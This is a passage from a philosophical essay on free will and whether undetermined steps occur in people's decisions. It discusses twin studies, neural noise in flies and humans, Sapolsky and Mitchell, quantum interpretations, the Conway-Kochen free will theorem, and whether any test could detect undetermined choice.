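The origination argument also traces choices back to things outside a person's control, but it blames determinism for the result. Whether an undetermined step helps depends on how far back the demand for responsibility goes:

| View | What Maya must already be responsible for | Would an undetermined step help? |
|---|---|---|
| Strawson | some of the mental features that explain her choice | No |
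| Kane | anything sufficient for her choice | Yes, by ending the regress |
| Hartman | nothing, for her first choices | The regress gives no reason to need one |

If the Basic Argument is sound, an undetermined step can't make anyone ultimately responsible. It could still make Maya an ultimate source in the origination argument's sense, because what she did wouldn't come wholly from outside her. But she would deserve no more credit than if her ancestry had settled everything.

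If Strawson's argument fails because step 2 demands too much, the origination argument could still be sound. Its first premise requires only that free people be the ultimate source of some of their choices, which is a much weaker demand. But that premise loses some of its support, because many people accept it after tracing a choice back to something the person had no part in and concluding that the choice wasn't really hers. Anyone who thinks Maya deserves credit for owning up, although she never chose the feelings that led her to do it, no longer reasons that way.

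Incompatibilists then need to explain why it would matter if those feelings had *guaranteed* that she would own up. One explanation, from the consequence argument, is that she would have had no alternative. Hartman points out that a lucky upbringing usually contributes to an action without guaranteeing it, so an incompatibilist can consistently accept this kind of luck and reject determinism. But he also thinks that if other kinds of luck can affect what people deserve, that is some evidence that luck in what determines us can too.

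The appeal to luck is weaker than it looks. Mele (1999), in *Ultimate Responsibility and Dumb Luck*, imagines a deterministic universe in which conditions millions of years ago ensured that Teresa would be exceptionally kind and Tammy would be a ruthless killer. He calls this "ultimate luck" and says it impresses libertarians much more than other luck does. Suppose instead that those conditions gave each woman a 0.99 chance of turning out as she did. Tammy would be almost as unlucky. The 1 in 100 chance of becoming someone better would make her responsible for what she became only if it was up to her which way she turned out.

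## Does nature contain undetermined steps of the right kind?

Libertarians claim that some undetermined steps occur in people's thoughts and decisions or in the formation of their characters, so the undetermined decay of an atom in a distant galaxy wouldn't be enough. Evidence on this claim comes from studies of why people differ, research on noise in the brain, and basic physics.

### What twins leave unexplained

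Identical twins who grow up together have almost the same genes and the same home, but they still turn out differently. Behaviour geneticists divide the variation in a trait, such as height or aggression, into three shares. Heritability is the share associated with genetic differences. The shared environment is whatever else makes children in the same family alike, and the nonshared environment is everything that makes identical twins differ.

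Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, in *Fifty Years of Twin Studies*, combined nearly all the twin studies published between 1958 and 2012, which covered 17,804 traits. On average, the correlation was 0.64 between identical twins and 0.34 between non-identical twins, where 1 would be a perfect match. Non-identical twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so doubling the gap between the two correlations gives a rough estimate for genes:

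- genes: 2 × (0.64 − 0.34) = 0.60
- shared environment: (2 × 0.34) − 0.64 = 0.04
- nonshared environment: 1 − 0.64 = 0.36

The studies' own estimates averaged 0.49 for genes and 0.17 for the shared environment, which leaves 0.34. The two methods divide the family resemblance differently, but both leave about a third of the variation unexplained by genes or the shared environment.

The shares of variation due to genes and to the shared environment differ from trait to trait. The shared environment accounts for 27 per cent of the variation in traits related to social values. In both twin and adoption studies, it contributes to differences in general cognitive ability in childhood but no longer does by adulthood. Morris (2025) reports in *Behavioral Genetics and Human Agency* that in Sweden, genes account for over half of the variation in violent offending, and differences between families for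 less than 15 per cent.

The psychologist Eric Turkheimer proposed in *Genetics and human agency* (2011) that the remainder reflects free will. Morris quotes him as saying, "The nonshared environment, in a phrase, is free will." On this view, the larger the remainder for a trait, the more control people have over it. Kathryn Paige Harden, a former student of Turkheimer's, treats the remainder as an upper limit on people's control, because some of it comes from chance in how their bodies develop. Bet On It's *Free Will and Behavioral Genetics* argues that if explaining everyone's choices by genes and measured surroundings would support determinism, failing to do so must support free will.

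But the remainder includes much that has nothing to do with choice. In an example from Slate Star Codex's *Non-Shared Environment Doesn’t Just Mean Schools And Peers* (2016), twins with the same ability earn different amounts because one happened to work for a bad chief executive. *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* points out that the remainder also includes measurement error and mutations that occur after conception. If people who take a personality test twice get scores that correlate at 0.85, measurement error alone accounts for 15% of the variation.

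A larger remainder doesn't mean more control either. Morris notes that Turkheimer's figures for the remainder are 0.5 for sexual orientation and 0.4 for criminality, so if a larger remainder did mean more control, people would have more control over whom they find attractive than over whether they commit crimes.

The remainder also doesn't measure how much is undetermined. Identical twins would differ even if determinism were true, because they can't stand in the same place, and one might catch an illness that the other avoids. And if an undetermined radioactive decay alters a gene in a fertilized egg that then splits into twins, both twins have the altered gene, so its effects count as genetic. The three shares separate what twins have in common from what they don't, and undetermined events can contribute to any of them.

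So a large remainder is weak evidence for undetermined choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of finding a large remainder is 0.9 if people make undetermined choices and 0.8 if countless small causes determine everything they do. Finding a large remainder then multiplies the odds of undetermined choices by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13.

Researchers have had little success finding those small causes. In *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability* (Psychiatry at the Margins), Turkheimer says that people's experiences together make them different from one another, but that nobody can separate the effects of individual experiences. Morris rightly replies that finding a cause doesn't make it a greater threat to freedom. He also argues that libertarianism can't fit a materialist outlook, on which all behaviour has earlier causes. This argument is too hasty, because Kane thinks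 free choices have earlier causes too.

### Chance in the wiring of a fly

Experiments on insects have identified one source of unexplained differences in behavior between individuals. In *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*, Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues (2020) watched fruit flies walk back and forth between two black stripes, which were surrounded by water so the flies couldn't reach them. Some flies walked almost straight, while others wandered. Each fly behaved much as before when tested again days later, with correlations of about 0.75. But inbred flies varied as much as others did, and the offspring of the flies that walked straightest walked no straighter than the offspring of those that wandered most.

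The difference came largely from a small group of neurons that link the two sides of the fly's visual system. As these neurons grow, neighbouring cells signal to each other, and a partly random process determines which of two areas each neuron connects to. In 103 flies, those with more lopsided wiring walked straighter. The correlation between lopsidedness and wandering was −0.67, so the wiring accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in wandering. When the researchers silenced the neurons, the correlation disappeared. Covering one eye, which makes a fly's vision lopsided, made flies walk straighter.

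Smell may work similarly. *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* links flies' preferences between two unpleasant smells to tiny differences at the synapses (junctions between neurons) where smell signals enter the brain. In a simulation of 3,062 neurons, random variation at those synapses reproduced the pattern of differences between real flies, but random variation elsewhere in the circuit did not.

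In TheScienceBreaker's *What makes us different*, Linneweber suggests that similar chance events may explain some of the differences between identical human twins. This is plausible, since human brains develop using the same cellular mechanisms. But "chance" here means that neither genes nor surroundings specify the result. Something else, such as the exact positions of molecules in the growing cells, might still determine it. Even if nothing did, a fly does nothing to bring about its own wiring. If Maya became honest because of how a few neurons happened to grow before she was born, that would be one more thing about her that she didn't choose.

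### Noise in the brain

Chance could also affect a brain while someone is deciding. When a signal reaches a synapse, the sending neuron may or may not release the chemical that passes the signal on. At many synapses in the brain, it does so less than half the time. Ion channels, the gates in a neuron's surface that let charged atoms through, also flicker open and shut. Much of this noise is thermal, caused by molecules jostling in warm fluid.

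In classical physics, this jostling is deterministic and looks random only because nobody can keep track of so many molecules. But quantum mechanics applies to molecules too, and collisions magnify small differences. Suppose quantum mechanics leaves a molecule's path uncertain by a millionth of the molecule's width, and each collision makes this uncertainty ten times larger. After six collisions, the uncertainty is as wide as the molecule, and it is no longer settled whether the molecule will hit the next one or miss it. Molecules in water collide trillions of times a second. So if quantum events are truly undetermined, thermal noise probably is too.

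The suggestion that ordinary noise in the brain is undetermined doesn't require the brain to maintain any delicate quantum state. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff have proposed that structures inside neurons do maintain such states, but the physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the states would last less than a trillionth of a second, far too short to affect a neuron. His calculation is a problem for their proposal, but not for the suggestion about ordinary noise.

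Whether noise can change a decision depends on how close the decision is. Suppose that 10,000 synapses each have a 0.3 chance of releasing their chemical, independently of one another. On average 3,000 will do so, and the typical variation (the standard deviation) is

√(10,000 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 46.

If Maya returns the wallet whenever at least 2,800 of them release it, the chance that she keeps it is about six in a million. If the threshold is 2,976 instead, the chance that she returns it is about 0.7, as it was for Torn Maya. Real decisions don't depend on a single count, and real synapses aren't independent, so their noise may average out less than it does here. But the example shows how noise could settle a close decision while hardly ever affecting one where the reasons strongly favor one option, which is roughly what Kane's theory requires.

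The neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell makes noise part of his defence of free will in *Free Agents* (2023). He argues that the lowest level of physics doesn't settle everything that happens, so the way a living thing is organized can also affect what happens. Neurons respond to patterns in the signals they receive, and many different arrangements of molecules can carry the same pattern. Mitchell concludes that an animal's behaviour is explained by what a pattern means to the animal rather than by the exact arrangement of molecules. Animals have also evolved to use noise, for example to make their escape from a predator hard to predict. For people, he favours something like a two-stage model, in which noise helps bring new ideas to mind.

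Robert Sapolsky argues in *Determined* (2023) that nature contains no undetermined steps of the right kind. He traces an action back through the brain activity of the previous second, the hormones of the previous hours, adolescence, childhood, life in the womb, genes and culture, and finds nothing that these influences didn't produce. He thinks quantum events are far too small to affect behaviour, because enormous numbers of them would have to add up instead of cancelling out. Even if they did affect it, he says, they would make people behave randomly rather than in ways that express who they are.

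Sapolsky is right that most small random events cancel out, but a close decision might depend on the few that don't. His list of influences doesn't establish determinism either. Hunger or a bad childhood can make an action much more likely without making it certain, and nobody has shown that all the influences together guarantee what a person does. His last argument is a version of the luck objection.

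Mitchell can reply that people don't simply act on whatever the noise produces, because they have goals and can reject a stupid idea. But, as with Briegel's artificial agent, this would be equally true if the noise were determined but patternless. And if meaning explains what an animal does because many arrangements of molecules carry the same message, it does so in a deterministic world too.

Sapolsky and Mitchell have debated in public, but they disagree partly about what free will would require. Mitchell thinks nobody should want the completely uninfluenced neurons that Sapolsky demands, because a person without a history would have no reasons to act on.

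In the 1980s, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked people to move a hand whenever they felt like it, and found that brain activity began to build up before they were aware of deciding to move. Many people took this as evidence against free will, but early activity can make a decision more likely without settling it. Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 that much of the build-up is random fluctuation, which sets off a movement when it crosses a threshold. Even if they are right, this only shows that noise affects the timing of a movement that didn't matter to anyone. Such a movement is more like the shopper's choice among several hundred identical cans of soup than Maya's choice about the wallet.

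### Is physics deterministic?

If the noise in Maya's brain is undetermined, that is because quantum events are undetermined. Quantum mechanics predicts the probabilities of experimental results extremely well, but physicists disagree about what happens when a particular result occurs. The theory's main equation, the Schrödinger equation, is deterministic. But when physicists apply it to a measurement, it describes a combination of all the possible results, while observers see only one.

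On collapse theories, the combination sometimes gives way to a single result, and nothing earlier settles which. On the theory of the physicist David Bohm, particles always have exact positions, which determine every result, and the probabilities reflect our ignorance of those positions. On the many-worlds interpretation, the combination never collapses, and every possible result occurs in some world. Suppose that quantum events in Torn Maya's brain give her a 0.7 chance of returning the wallet:

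| Interpretation | Do the complete state and the laws allow only one future? | What happens to Torn Maya? |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse theories | No | She makes one choice, and the past left open which |
| Bohm's theory | Yes | She makes one choice, which the particles' earlier positions helped to settle |
| Many-worlds | Yes, counting all the worlds together | She returns the wallet in some worlds and keeps it in others |

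Stoica (2024), in *Freedom in the Many-Worlds Interpretation*, says that physicists still don't know whether nature is deterministic at the smallest scale, or whether people's decisions ever make use of quantum chance. Quantum mechanics has refuted the simple clockwork picture of classical physics, but not every deterministic theory.

Many-worlds seems to give people real alternatives, since both of Maya's choices happen. Stoica argues that it provides a physical basis for alternatives that other theories lack, and that it is compatible with something very like Chisholm's view of a person as a prime mover. The physicist Nicolas Gisin objects that many-worlds forces choices on us and makes every possible choice happen anyway.

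Gisin's objection is strong if free will requires an undetermined step. If God replayed Alice's choice a thousand times in a many-worlds universe, every replay would give the same result, with Alice lying in some worlds and telling the truth in others. She could not tell the truth in all of them. Within a single world, the past doesn't settle what Alice does, but that is because the past leads to all the worlds, not because she made hers the honest one. A compatibilist has less reason to worry. If Maya cares much more about the owner than about the money, the worlds in which she keeps the wallet have a tiny share of the total probability because of her values.

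Stoica also describes a more radical idea, that the universe's starting conditions are partly unspecified and our choices fill them in. If so, people would have some choice about the distant past, and a premise of the consequence argument would be false. The idea is consistent with known physics, but that isn't evidence that it is true.

Some physicists have looked for a third possibility besides determinism and chance. In *The Free Will Function*, Hossenfelder (2012) points out that every current candidate for a fundamental law is deterministic, random or a mixture of the two. She imagines an agent who faces a series of choices, each with ten options numbered 0 to 9. A "free will function" picks the option each time by reading the digits of an endless decimal backwards, starting from a point very far along. Nobody could predict the agent's next choice from any record of past ones, but the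 function fixes it exactly, so it isn't random.

This proposal doesn't give the agent control. Hossenfelder compares the function to a fundamental law of nature. If it is a law, then the past and the laws together entail each choice, and the agent has no more control over this law than over gravity. If it isn't a law, we still need to know what makes it the agent's own.

### The free will theorem

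The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen proved a result whose name suggests that physics has settled the matter. Conway and Kochen (2008), in *The Strong Free Will Theorem*, consider particles that have a property called spin, which experimenters can measure along any direction. For particles of one kind, called spin 1, the square of the result is always 0 or 1. The theorem has three assumptions:

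- SPIN: measuring the squared spin in three directions at right angles always gives two 1s and one 0, in some order.
- TWIN: experimenters can prepare two such particles so that they give the same answer when measured in the same direction, however far apart they are.
- MIN: suppose the two experiments are too far apart for light to travel from one to the other in time. Then experimenter B can freely choose any of 33 particular directions without affecting particle *a*'s response, and experimenter A can freely choose any of 40 sets of three directions without affecting particle *b*'s.

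"Freely" here means only that the choice is not a function of what happened earlier. By the theorem, if these assumptions hold, a particle's response is not a function of anything earlier either.

To prove this, suppose that the past does fix both responses. By MIN, *b*'s response depends only on the direction *w* in which B measures it, so we can call it *f*(*w*). By TWIN, if A measures *a* in the directions *x*, *y* and *z*, the responses must be *f*(*x*), *f*(*y*) and *f*(*z*). By SPIN, exactly one of these is 0. So *f* would have to assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the 33 directions so that every set of three directions at right angles has exactly one 0. Kochen and Ernst Specker showed in 1967 that assignments of this kind are impossible, and the 33 directions, which were found later, make the proof short. So the past can't fix both responses.

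The theorem assumes that experimenters are free, so using it to argue for human freedom would be circular. Hossenfelder points out that it can equally well be read in reverse, as showing that if particles aren't free in this sense, then neither are experimenters. Conway and Kochen accept that determinism is formally consistent, since a determinist can say that the experimenters' choices were fixed "from the dawn of time", but they think no evidence supports it any more.

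The theorem also does not rule out the main deterministic theories. Bohm's theory violates MIN, because in it a measurement in one place can instantly affect a distant particle. The proof assumes that each measurement has just one result, so it does not apply to many-worlds. According to *On the Free Will Theorem of Conway and Kochen*, the theorem rules out only deterministic models that satisfy MIN, and an argument that John Bell published in 1964 had already ruled these out. *On the Free Will Theorem* (2022) gives a version of the proof that does not use choice or free will, which suggests that human freedom is not essential to the result.

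Conway and Kochen suggest that the freedom of particles ultimately explains our own. They deny that this freedom is mere randomness, because entangled particles give matching results in a way that no pair of ordinary coins could. But this matching doesn't show that a particle controls its result, since it has no reasons for producing that result and couldn't have reconsidered it.

### Could any test find an undetermined chooser?

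In *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, Hadley argues that nobody could ever find out whether people make undetermined choices. He imagines a clockwork figure that pours a cup of tea when someone inserts a coin, and then either drinks it or leaves it. If the figure drinks every second time, anyone watching would soon notice. But with ten cogs that each have ten settings, the mechanism has ten billion states, and nobody could work out the rule by watching. An engineer could also record the output of a quantum random number generator and cut the results into a wheel. The figure would then behave exactly like an undetermined figure driven by the generator, although its every move would be fixed in advance.

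Hadley concludes that there is no evidence that people's decisions are undetermined, and that no conceivable test could distinguish them from those of a complicated enough machine. The one exception he mentions is experiments on pairs of linked particles, which can rule out whole classes of deterministic explanation. But these experiments require large distances and careful isolation from the surroundings, and he finds it inconceivable that such conditions exist in our heads.

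He is right about behaviour. Any record of Maya's choices, however long, is finite, and a machine with those choices built into it would produce the same record. An undetermined chooser could also happen to produce any record. So watching what people do can't show whether their choices are determined.

But scientists can also study what happens inside a brain. They might trace a close decision back to whether a few synapses released their chemical, and trace that to the motion of particular molecules. If that motion is undetermined according to the best theory of those molecules, this would be good evidence that the decision was too. A hidden list written in advance could also reproduce the clicks of a Geiger counter, but most physicists don't take that as a reason to believe such a list exists. This evidence would still depend on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, and experiments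 may never distinguish collapse theories from all their deterministic rivals.

Some libertarian theories may be easier to test. In *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism*, Nayakar, Omkar and Srikanth (2012) argue that a will that wasn't part of the physical process would change the probabilities that physics predicts. Suppose physics gives Maya a 0.7 chance of returning the wallet, but her will raises it to 0.72. To detect the difference reliably, researchers would need nearly 5,000 decisions made from the same physical state, and nobody can return a brain to the same state even once. Nayakar, Omkar and Srikanth accept that, in practice, such effects would be hard to tell apart from noise in the brain. A believer in agent causation could instead say, as O'Connor does about going to the pub, that people control their choices without changing the probabilities. That avoids any conflict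 with physics, but it also means that no measurement could count in the view's favour.
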